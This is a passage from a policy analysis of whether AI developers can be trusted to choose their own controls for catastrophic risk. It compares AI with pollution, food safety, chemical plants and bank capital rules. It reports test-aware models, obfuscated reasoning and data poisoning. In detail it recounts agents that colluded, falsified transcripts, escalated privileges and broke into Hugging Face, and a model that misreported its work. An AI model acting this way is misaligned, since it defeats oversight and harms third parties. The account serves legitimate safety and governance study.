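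A firm's tests can miss deceptive behaviour if models behave better when they recognise a test. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained models to follow a written rule against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, then tested them in 26 evaluations that differed from the training material. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and when the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

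Anthropic ran an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. According to the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, in about 13% of the audit transcripts the model said it suspected it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such suspicions, the model misbehaved more in some cases. Suppressing this activity is one of the better checks available because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

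If training penalises a model for what it writes, its writing can stop being informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a second model, which read its reasoning, saw an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to leave the intention out. Google later ran into the same problem by accident, as it described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had also applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a great success. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from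 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning, and Baker and colleagues also advise against putting strong pressure on it. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The finding about sabotage is subject to the same caveat about tests.

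A good result may also go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reported that contaminating 1–5% of a model's training data was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. A business that customised a model with slightly bad data could therefore invalidate the developer's findings.

These problems are not limited to firms that choose their own controls. A government laboratory would also struggle with a model that recognises tests, and would usually have less access to the model's internal activity, raw reasoning and training history. The firm is therefore best placed to detect deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. But it also decides whether an ambiguous result counts as a pass, and the weak incentive and missing loss record can also affect that decision.

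### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

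The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep each agent isolated. But about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal server, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

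Many of these agents had exercises that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report, there were 198 of these among the 898 exercises, and they made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises. They held back from using this method because they believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. It didn't, but because of this belief hundreds of agents began working on ways to fool the scorer.

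The two reports differ on why the agents broke in. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal, in which case better-hidden answers might have prevented the attack. The outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. That would be a more worrying form of test awareness than simply noticing that they were being tested.

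The break-in was power-seeking in the sense used here, since the agents gained access far beyond what their task allowed. It is less clear whether it was deceptive. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had successfully falsified some of the record of what they were doing. Greenblatt (2026) says in his summary of the investigation that these were small trials and easy to notice, and that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the most severe cases, an agent proposed a malicious code change under a misleading description. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless those logs are different from the transcripts the investigators read. Even when an agent falsifies a transcript to fool a scoring program, any person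 who reads it later sees the falsified version.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on the same server, and by 26 May an internal team had seen both the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents then overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant, and agents began building a new one on 8 July.

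Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The outside investigation doesn't settle why they did not. OpenAI set the investigation's dates and questions and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say that any redaction important to their conclusions is noted in the text. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope, so outsiders have only the company's own account of how well they worked.

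### Which declared risk covered the break-in?

OpenAI had two published policies at the time, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The second explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and draws on ISO/IEC 42001 among other standards. Four categories in the two policies come close to describing what happened.

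| Category | What it has in common with the break-in | Why it did not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (Preparedness Framework, tracked) | Mentions models that bypass sandboxes and monitoring | Requires safeguards against misaligned models for "large-scale internal deployment", which need not include a test |
| Long-range autonomy (Preparedness Framework, research) | A long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Leads to a safeguards report if the model also reaches a threshold in a tracked category |
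| Undermining safeguards (Preparedness Framework, research) | Deception and sabotage of safeguards | Asks that safeguards withstand whatever behaviour the company has discovered |
| Loss of control (Frontier Governance Framework) | A model that evades its developer's controls | Covers internal models only "in some cases"; most of its risk tiers are "exploratory" |

OpenAI had therefore listed the risk, arguably several times. An auditor who compared the incident with the company's categories would find no obvious gap. The Frontier Governance Framework's definition of loss of control fits the break-in well. However, its threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, which is far above what happened.

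OpenAI had a suitable control, but its own ranking of risks led it to use that control elsewhere. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the main training runs of its frontier models, because it considered those the highest-risk work. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards, it tried the automated reviewer it already used in its products on some of the agents' transcripts from the incident, and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

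This fits the third kind of omission described earlier, in which a firm recognises a risk but its controls don't cover it. It gives less support to the idea that firms never think of deceptive or power-seeking models. The judgment-proof problem doesn't explain it well either, because monitoring a test run would have cost little compared with the pauses and rebuilding that followed. It seems likelier that staff expected the sandbox to hold, and that nobody had yet seen a large group of agents attack another company without authorisation. OpenAI has since said it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

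### When a firm's own tests work

Two months later, OpenAI's own tests led it to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that it did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

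These are mild forms of deceptive and power-seeking behaviour, and OpenAI found them with tests it chose itself. In Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain says the company wants its model development to be safe whether a model stays inside the company or goes to users. A detailed government rule might have led to the same decision, but probably later, because outsiders would first have had to learn that the model existed.

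The $10 billion example leaves out other reasons for firms to care. A scandal drives away customers and staff long before a court awards damages. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and European officials have made inquiries, so even an incident with no deaths can be expensive. Trout thinks an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. That gives every firm a reason to prevent one, but each would bear only a share of the damage, so some may leave the effort to others.

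Firms know their models best, but they may still overlook warning signs in their own records. After the break-in, OpenAI searched the records of millions of training and evaluation runs. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more frequent during one run that shaped the main model behind the attack. In some cases training had rewarded these attempts. In one, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no means of setting it, so it gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and got credit for the task. Nobody outside the company could have done this search. The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could have searched earlier, but says that hindsight helped it recognise what to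 look for.

The cancelled release is strong evidence that self-chosen tests can catch this kind of behaviour, but weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. An agent that misleads its users or oversteps their instructions is a faulty product, so OpenAI's commercial interests matched the public's. OpenAI could also see the decline easily by comparing the model with its predecessor. Zeff calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer dropping a new release over safety. Nobody can say how many other models should have failed, because developers set the standard and outsiders see mainly the models that pass.

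### Can the behaviour still count as improbable?

OpenAI attributes the break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible exercises, a very persistent model, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal. These factors were linked, so they were more likely to coincide than three independent factors, which would coincide in one run in a thousand if each had a 10% chance. OpenAI itself found that agents were more likely to join the message board and the attack when their exercises were harder and they had worked on them for longer. A persistent agent with an impossible exercise has plenty of time to look around, and what it discovers then reaches hundreds of others. OpenAI also describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in an unintended way, as a common problem present in all current frontier language models.

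Other companies have had similar trouble. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had disclosed agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A developer that now gives "the model evades our controls" the lowest likelihood score would be ignoring these incidents.

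None of these incidents killed anyone, and an agent that cheats in an examination is far less dangerous than one that nobody can stop. A firm could reasonably rate the behaviour as frequent and still think a catastrophe improbable. To show its reasoning, it would have to estimate how often such incidents would lead to a catastrophe. If there were 20 serious incidents a year across the industry, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.2% if one in 10,000 incidents led to one, and about 18% if one in 100 did. No one has measured that fraction, and it probably changes as models become more capable.

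Firms can now count how often the behaviour occurs, but they still have to judge how likely it is to escalate. A risk register with a single line for "loss of control" hides this difference, and lets a firm use the absence of catastrophes as a reason to ignore incidents it has already had. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The log would supply the number of incidents, but estimating their frequency also requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which only the companies have.

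## What do evaluations of management-based regulation show?

In the United States, management-based regulation has reduced toxic pollution and food poisoning. The evidence that it prevents rare disasters is much weaker, partly because too few occur to show whether regulation makes them less frequent. Those who advocate this approach for AI mainly cite the pollution and food studies, so their case depends largely on whether those results would carry over to a risk such as loss of control.

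### The case for letting firms choose

A rule applies the same requirement to everything it covers, so it works best when those things are alike and stay alike. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI systems differ widely and keep changing. A regulator can make every car pass the same braking test, but one language model may draft contracts, explain rashes and write code, and its developer may retrain it the next month. Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they target. If the law barred developers from using race as an input, a model could still discriminate by using postcode as a proxy, and the ban might make it harder for developers to find and correct the problem.

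The argument is strongest for general-purpose models, which Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare to a Swiss army knife. They find a weakness in each alternative they consider. A performance standard needs a known problem and a way to measure it. So does compulsory disclosure of test results, and firms may learn to score well without becoming much safer. Liability applies only after the harm, and victims may be unable to prove what caused it. They conclude that management-based regulation is arguably the only strategy equipped for such varied risks, though they would combine it with the others.

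They also think firms are much better placed than regulators to learn how people use a model and what can go wrong with it. OpenAI's search of its own records after the Hugging Face break-in supports this. But they attach the condition that firms "have the right incentives", which is least likely to be true for a catastrophe that would cost far more than the firm is worth.

Coglianese and Crum accept that targeted prescriptive rules can be combined with a management system. For example, the law could require a chatbot to give crisis line details to anyone who asks how to harm themselves. Such rules suit well-specified problems with an obvious remedy, while firms use the management system to keep looking for other problems. Coglianese and Crum would also let regulators be stricter where an AI tool has already caused trouble, by requiring more monitoring and disclosure or even approving the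 firm's management plan. Such oversight is much more demanding than certification under ISO/IEC 42001.

They also warn that firms may relax their efforts if regulators stop paying attention, and that good results are "never guaranteed". As evidence that management-based regulation can work, they cite one study of toxic pollution and one of contaminated juice.

### Toxic releases in fourteen states

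In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals. Manufacturing plants had to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk, but the laws did not prescribe a technology or a limit. A manager could have filed a plan without changing anything at the plant.

Many plants evidently did more than that. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants over time and compared those under planning laws with the rest. Plants under the laws made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to cut pollution at the source, which usually means changing a process or a material rather than treating the waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that plants under the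 laws achieved a reduction nearly 60,000 pounds larger than comparable plants did.

This is probably the best evidence that a duty to plan can change what firms do. The harm was frequent because plants release chemicals throughout the year, and they report the amounts annually, so managers and regulators could see whether a plan was working. But total weight is a crude measure of danger, because a plant could reduce it a lot by cutting a bulky, mildly toxic solvent while leaving a tank of a lethal chemical untouched.

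The 60,000-pound figure also doesn't show how long the advantage lasted. It could well have faded, because a plant is likely to find the cheapest savings in its first plan, leaving less to find in later ones. This matters for AI because a developer would need to look for new risks with each model.

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied related state programmes using data on nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003. Most programmes offered help, such as hotlines, site visits, seminars and grants, though some states also charged filing fees and fined plants that failed to report. None required plants to pollute less, but the programmes reduced a plant's annual releases by 11–15% on average. States with planning laws may have offered similar help, so it is harder to credit their results to the planning requirement alone.

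Bui and Kapon also found that plants responded to fees and penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Deceptive behaviour by an AI model is much harder to monitor than emissions from a chimney. The programmes' technical help reduced only releases that conventional pollution rules did not already cover.

### Contaminated juice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires juice processors to use HACCP, the hazard analysis method that meat plants also follow. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimated that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its cost. The study used illness data from 1998 to 2008 and a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that a rule covers with the change in a group it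 doesn't, so that a general improvement in food safety, for instance, is not counted as an effect of the rule.

Food poisoning is also a frequent harm. The last group of processors came under the rule in January 2004, so the data cover only about five years in which it applied to all processors.

Two features of the rule limit what we can learn from it about self-scoped controls. According to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*, processors had to establish controls for any hazards "likely to occur". That wording suits bacteria in apple juice, but an AI firm using it could leave out a catastrophe, however severe, because it was unlikely. The FDA also required processors to reduce the most resistant relevant microbe 100,000-fold, so some of the benefit may have come from this fixed target rather than from processors' own hazard analysis.

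### Chemical accidents

Chemical plants are a closer comparison for catastrophic AI risk, because a single accident can kill many people outside the firm. In 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Risk Management Program rule, which covers plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. Each plant must run an accident prevention programme, prepare for emergencies and record its accidents over the previous five years. It must also estimate how far the damage could spread in a worst case that the EPA defines, even if it thinks that case will never happen.

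In *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007) compared the accident histories that 10,446 plants filed in 1999–2000 with those the same plants filed five years later.

| Measure | Change between the two filings |
|---|---|
| Reported accidents | Significant fall |
| Accidents that injured employees or contractors | Fall, which explains most of the overall decline |
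| Accidents with consequences outside the plant | No fall |
| Severity of consequences, in every category | No significant change |
| Stocks of dangerous substances, relative to the legal thresholds | Significant rise |

Workers may have become safer because plants moved them into protected control rooms, kept fewer people near dangerous processes or improved maintenance. Kleindorfer and colleagues think changes in how plants reported injuries could also explain some or all of the fall. They call the original estimates of the rule's benefits "very optimistic".

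The study compares the same plants before and after the rule, with no comparison group of plants exempt from it, so other changes in the industry could have improved or worsened the results. In the earlier period, the 1992 workplace chemical safety rule already required much the same prevention practices. Output and stocks of dangerous substances were also rising, so plants whose off-site accidents held steady may have become somewhat safer relative to the amount of hazardous material they held.

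Some plants may have improved by leaving the programme. The number of plants that filed fell from 15,145 to 12,065, largely because owners reduced their stocks below the threshold or switched to safer materials. Water treatment works, for example, replaced chlorine gas with other disinfectants. These plants had removed much of the danger, but the comparison of plants that filed twice leaves them out, so it may understate what the rule achieved. However, the incentive to make these changes came from the government's list of substances and quantities, not from the plants' own choice of risks. Kleindorfer and colleagues also warn that some plants may have failed to file.

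The EPA's own measurements were still a problem well over a decade after the programme began. In an evaluation document, EPA (2015) set out a plan for better data on inspections, accidents and risk, and discussed what a statistically valid pilot study would require.

### Why a clean record proves so little

The 2018 National Academies study of high-hazard industries found that rules against rare disasters are hard to evaluate. The main reason is that many years can pass without a disaster by chance. If disasters happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and the government introduces a rule that has no effect. The chance of ten years without a disaster is still *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 61%, so the rule will probably look like a success. The chance of no disaster falls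 to 5% only after about 60 years.

A good rule that halves the rate would raise the chance of ten clean years only to 78%. Someone who initially thought the rule equally likely to be good or useless should, after ten clean years, put the chance that it is good at about 56%. The 60-year test would also reject most good rules, because an industry under such a rule would have only a 22% chance of going 60 years without a disaster. A disaster in the first ten years would be weak evidence that the rule is useless, since the chance of one is 22% under the good rule and 39% under the useless one.

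Regulators might have to wait decades to learn whether a management-based rule prevents major disasters, as offshore oil and gas shows. The United States has required offshore operators to run safety and environmental management systems since 2011, the year after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Britain has required a safety case, a documented argument that an installation is safe, since the early 1990s. If major disasters would otherwise happen once every 20 years on average, there would be a 47% chance of seeing none in 15 years, and a 22% chance of seeing none in 30, even if the rule had no effect. The absence of major disasters in either country would therefore be weak evidence that its rule worked. Comparing countries is also difficult because they differ in weather, equipment and the age of their platforms.

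Having more sites makes evaluation easier, but only for events that are common enough. *Linking OII and RMP*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) gives the share of 15,219 American chemical facilities that reported each kind of accident over about five years. The table converts these shares into numbers of facilities and shows what would happen if a rule halved those numbers. Its last row is hypothetical.

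| Outcome | Facilities affected in five years | Expected number if a rule halved it | Would comparing two five-year periods reveal the fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | About 550 | 275 | Yes |
| Evacuation or sheltering indoors | About 170 | 85 | Yes |
| Environmental damage | About 75 | 38 | Almost certainly |
| Death | About 17 | 8 or 9 | Less than half the time |
| A national disaster every 20 years | 0.25 | 0.125 | No |

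Even with data on every plant in the country, researchers would probably not detect it if a rule halved the number of plants with fatal accidents. But they should be able to detect a large change in accidents that force neighbours to evacuate. Kleindorfer and colleagues studied more than 10,000 plants and found no fall in accidents with off-site consequences. This is informative because a halving would have been hard to miss with that many plants.

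Frontier AI has only a few developers, so an evaluator could not make up for the rarity of disasters by studying thousands of firms. The evaluator could instead count smaller events that might lead to a disaster. Offshore regulators count gas leaks because a leak can lead to an explosion.

### Does everyday safety prevent disasters?

Many safety managers believe that a firm that prevents small accidents will also prevent large ones, because the same careful culture prevents both. If they are right, the encouraging results for frequent harms should also hold for rare ones.

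Elliott and colleagues tested this belief using data on 1,086 chemical facilities from 1996 to 2000. They measured everyday safety by the rate of work-related injuries and illnesses that employers report to the workplace safety regulator, and major accidents by the chemical accidents that facilities report to the EPA.

Facilities that had had a severe accident reported fewer everyday injuries and illnesses than the others, at 2.6 per 100 full-time workers a year against 3.5. A severe accident was one that caused a death, an evacuation or sheltering, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage. However, the comparison mixes very different businesses. Poultry processors have many everyday injuries and relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and much more explosive material.

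Elliott and colleagues therefore adjusted for the quantity and danger of the chemicals on each site. The relationship then largely disappeared, and they found no statistically significant link between everyday injuries and major accidents. Facilities with very high injury rates seemed to have more chemical accidents that hurt people, but this could easily have been chance.

Only 53 of the matched facilities had had a severe accident, so the study could have missed a moderate link between everyday safety and disasters. Still, it gives managers a reason not to treat a low injury rate as proof that a plant won't explode. An independent panel attributed that mistake to BP after the 2005 accident at its Texas City refinery. Managers may also focus on everyday injuries for financial reasons, because reducing them soon lowers a firm's compensation costs, while the savings from preventing an explosion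 are uncertain and distant.

Most practitioners, according to Elliott and colleagues, still believe that an effective management system is the key to preventing major accidents. They explain the disappointing data by saying that the rules did not get firms to adopt effective systems. This may be true, but researchers can test it only if somebody defines an effective system in advance. Otherwise they can treat every accident as proof that the plant's system was ineffective.

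The severe accidents in this study, such as those causing an evacuation or $100,000 of damage, were also much smaller than a catastrophe like Bhopal. Even a strong link would therefore not have shown whether good everyday management prevents the very worst accidents.

### Certification: real change or paperwork?

The effects of certification are hard to measure because firms usually choose whether to seek it. Well-run firms may be more likely to apply, in which case certified firms would perform better even if certification changed nothing.

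ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems, is a useful comparison for ISO/IEC 42001 because firms set their own environmental goals under it. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for past emissions, legal compliance and the fact that facilities choose whether to join. This is good evidence of some real change, but the harm was again a routine one that regulators already measured.

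Other results are less clear. In a study described by Coglianese and Nash, Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities. They compared facilities that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer insisted with facilities that had neither a system nor a customer demanding one. Those with a system reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, but no significant difference in other areas. Managers supplied these figures themselves, and those who had worked on installing a system may be inclined to see improvements.

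In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel matched employers certified to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with uncertified ones in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. They found that certified companies were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is about product quality, so there was little reason to expect a larger effect on safety, but the result is another reason not to use injury counts to measure how much harm people suffer.

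Evaluators can also easily credit a programme with improvements that came before it. In 1998, the EPA and the metal-finishing industry launched the Strategic Goals Program, a voluntary scheme that measured progress from 1992. About 300 firms joined and showed reductions in their environmental impact. Jason Scott Johnston, whose study Coglianese and Nash also report, found that many of these improvements had happened before the programme began, and judged the programme's effect limited at best. An AI developer could similarly make a management system seem to have improved safety by certifying practices it already had.

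Conventional enforcement seems to have produced much of the improvement in another case, the EPA's effort to clean up the Charles River in Boston. The effort set a public goal and drew managers' attention to water quality, and the river became significantly cleaner. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson argued that the inspections and enforcement actions that came with the goal played a major part.

Bui and Kapon reviewed research on voluntary environmental programmes, including ISO 14001, and found no consensus on whether they work. Studies of the same programme sometimes reach opposite conclusions. This may be partly because programmes differ and researchers measure different outcomes, and partly because firms that don't join can pick up ideas from those that do. If non-members improve as a result, comparing them with members will understate the benefit.

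Researchers and officials at a Harvard conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise disagreed about what a management system does. One suggested that whatever leads managers to adopt a system would have led them to improve anyway. A consultant said that companies which want to manage themselves well get better results than companies under pressure. If so, studies of companies that adopt systems voluntarily will exaggerate what a legal requirement could achieve. But the article also allows that some well-meaning managers may be unable to make much progress without a formal system, in which case a requirement would help them act on their intentions.

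### How far the results carry over to catastrophic AI risk

The results for pollution and food probably carry over to the AI harms that most resemble them, such as buggy code, data leaks and agents deleting the wrong files. These problems happen often enough to be counted, and a firm that reduces them will usually please its customers. A legal duty to look for them could well make them less common.

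Much of what made planning work is missing for rare catastrophes. Coglianese and Nash expect firms to adopt the improvements they find through required planning when these benefit both the environment and profits. But firms that search for catastrophic risks will often find controls that are worth their cost to society but not to the firm. A firm under a planning law might discover such a control, write it down and reject it. Similarly, many participants at the Harvard conference thought that the largest improvements in pollution need big investments or a different business strategy, and that management-based strategies alone would not bring these about.

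The prospects are better where one control reduces both everyday and catastrophic harm. A waterworks that stops using chlorine gas prevents both small leaks and its worst possible accident. An AI developer that limits which servers its agents can reach should have fewer everyday mishaps, and a model that tried to escape human control could reach fewer servers. Better training against invented citations reduces only everyday harm, though it might do more for the developer's reputation.

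Researchers sympathetic to flexible regulation have drawn modest conclusions from this evidence. Coglianese and Nash think management-based strategies deserve serious consideration, but doubt that their results are large or reliable enough to make them the main tool of environmental protection. Bennear and Coglianese (2012), in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, reviewed a wider group of flexible policies and found that many "can sometimes work, to some degree". They left open whether the gains, some of them only potential, justify using such policies more. These judgements concern pollution, for which the evidence is much better than for disasters.

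The evidence doesn't favour fixed rules by default. A law that prescribed particular tests for deceptive behaviour would face the same 60-year wait for proof, and the tests might be out of date within months. For the worst outcomes, a government has to choose mainly by reasoning about how each approach would work, then check that reasoning against smaller events.

The most useful events to count would be ones that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, such as an agent leaving its sandbox or falsifying its logs. Customer complaints about wrong answers are more like the slips and cuts in Elliott and colleagues' injury data. Regulators would also have to define which events count. An American chemical plant must report an accident that injures one employee badly enough to need medical treatment, whereas the equivalent European threshold was six people hospitalized for at least a day. In the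 early 2000s, the American system covered fewer than five times as many plants as the European one but, according to Kleindorfer and colleagues, received about ten times as many accident reports.

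## What happened when banks, aircraft makers and nuclear operators judged their own rare risks?

Large banks, Boeing and the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant each estimated a rare risk themselves, and all of them underestimated it. Their estimates determined how much protection they had to provide. The evidence is strongest for the banks, because researchers could compare hundreds of thousands of their estimates with what happened, including for the many loans that borrowers repaid. The aircraft and nuclear examples are single cases that ended badly, so we learn more from them about how a low estimate removes a safeguard than about how often this happens.

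### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Owners tend to want less capital than is good for the public because a government may rescue a failing bank, so regulators set a minimum. The international Basel I agreement of 1988 put loans into a few broad groups and set a fixed capital requirement for each. An unsecured €100 loan to a company required €8 of capital whether the company was sound or shaky, which gave banks a reason to prefer shaky companies that paid more interest.

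Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let a bank use its own models instead if the supervisor approved them. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Regulators set the formula that turns this probability into a risk weight, and the bank needs capital equal to 8% of the weighted loan. If a company's estimated default probability is 0.38%, the risk weight is 65% and a €100 loan needs about €5.20 of capital. At 0.54%, the weight is 76% and the loan needs about €6.10. The risk weight rises most steeply at the lowest probabilities, so the same small cut in the estimate saves the most capital on the safest borrowers.

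Every bank had to include default in its list of risks, but it could choose its own estimate of how likely each default was. A low estimate reduced the capital the bank had to hold, and that capital was the control.

### What German banks reported

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted their own models, and nearly all of these banks were large. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years these banks had some loans under the new approach and others awaiting approval. The banks estimated default probabilities for both groups of loans, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected their capital requirements.

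| Averages for the 45 banks | Estimate sets the capital | Estimate doesn't yet set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly records of loans | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Estimated default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight implied by the estimates | 49% | 59% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' estimates were about a third too low where they determined how much capital the banks had to hold, and somewhat too high where nothing depended on them. The recession can't explain the difference, because it affected both groups.

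The approved portfolios might have contained different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also compared banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. These should be similar, because a default on one loan normally counts as a default on all. But estimates used to set a bank's capital were 22–29% lower than estimates that weren't.

The gap between estimates and outcomes was widest for the loans that the banks called safest. The table divides the loans under approved models into four equal groups.

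| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Actual defaults, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured, from the estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | Almost 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12–0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39–1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Sorting loans by the banks' own estimates exaggerates this pattern, because loans whose estimates were too low by chance tend to end up in the lowest group. But chance alone would have made the estimates in the highest group too high, and they were also too low. Behn and colleagues calculated from actual default rates that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans, about €24 billion of it for the lowest group.

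Several results suggest that incentives played a part. Banks with less capital to spare, and banks that depended more on lending for their income, gave lower risk estimates for the same company in the same year. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that their loan officers knew these loans were riskier than reported. The interest rates are less certain, because the researchers inferred them from repayment records and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Larger banks underreported less than smaller ones, which doesn't fit the idea that the most sophisticated firms cheat the most.

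### What the bank supervisors could see

Supervisors did far more than an auditor does under ISO/IEC 42001. They approved a model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years, and the bank had to validate it annually. They could also ask for changes if loan officers overrode the model's results too often.

The underreporting that these checks missed was mostly in new loans. When a portfolio moved to the new approach, the estimates for existing borrowers didn't fall, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. But loans from the year after the reform turned out worse, compared with their estimates, than loans from the year before. By 2010 the difference was about one percentage point. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped entering unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers, into models the supervisor had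 already approved. Supervisors also examined hundreds of models one at a time, so they had few defaults to judge each one by, and they didn't see the interest rates.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and deliberate underreporting is only one possible explanation. The winner's curse may have contributed, since the most optimistic bank is the most likely to win a company's business. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, though a bank that won loans through optimism would presumably have charged less interest, not more. They also considered whether rigid rules had stopped banks from correcting their models. Banks that could estimate more of the inputs themselves had lower risk weights and higher losses, which is evidence against this explanation, but the comparison was too weak statistically to settle the matter.

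The study also gives a good reason to use firms' own assessments, because the approved models were better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default. A bank's model could therefore rank risks well while understating all of them. Behn and colleagues don't judge whether the reform did more harm than good, since it also increased lending by the banks that used it. But they favour simpler rules with less discretion, and later Basel rules limit how low a bank's own models can set its capital requirements.

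### Trading losses

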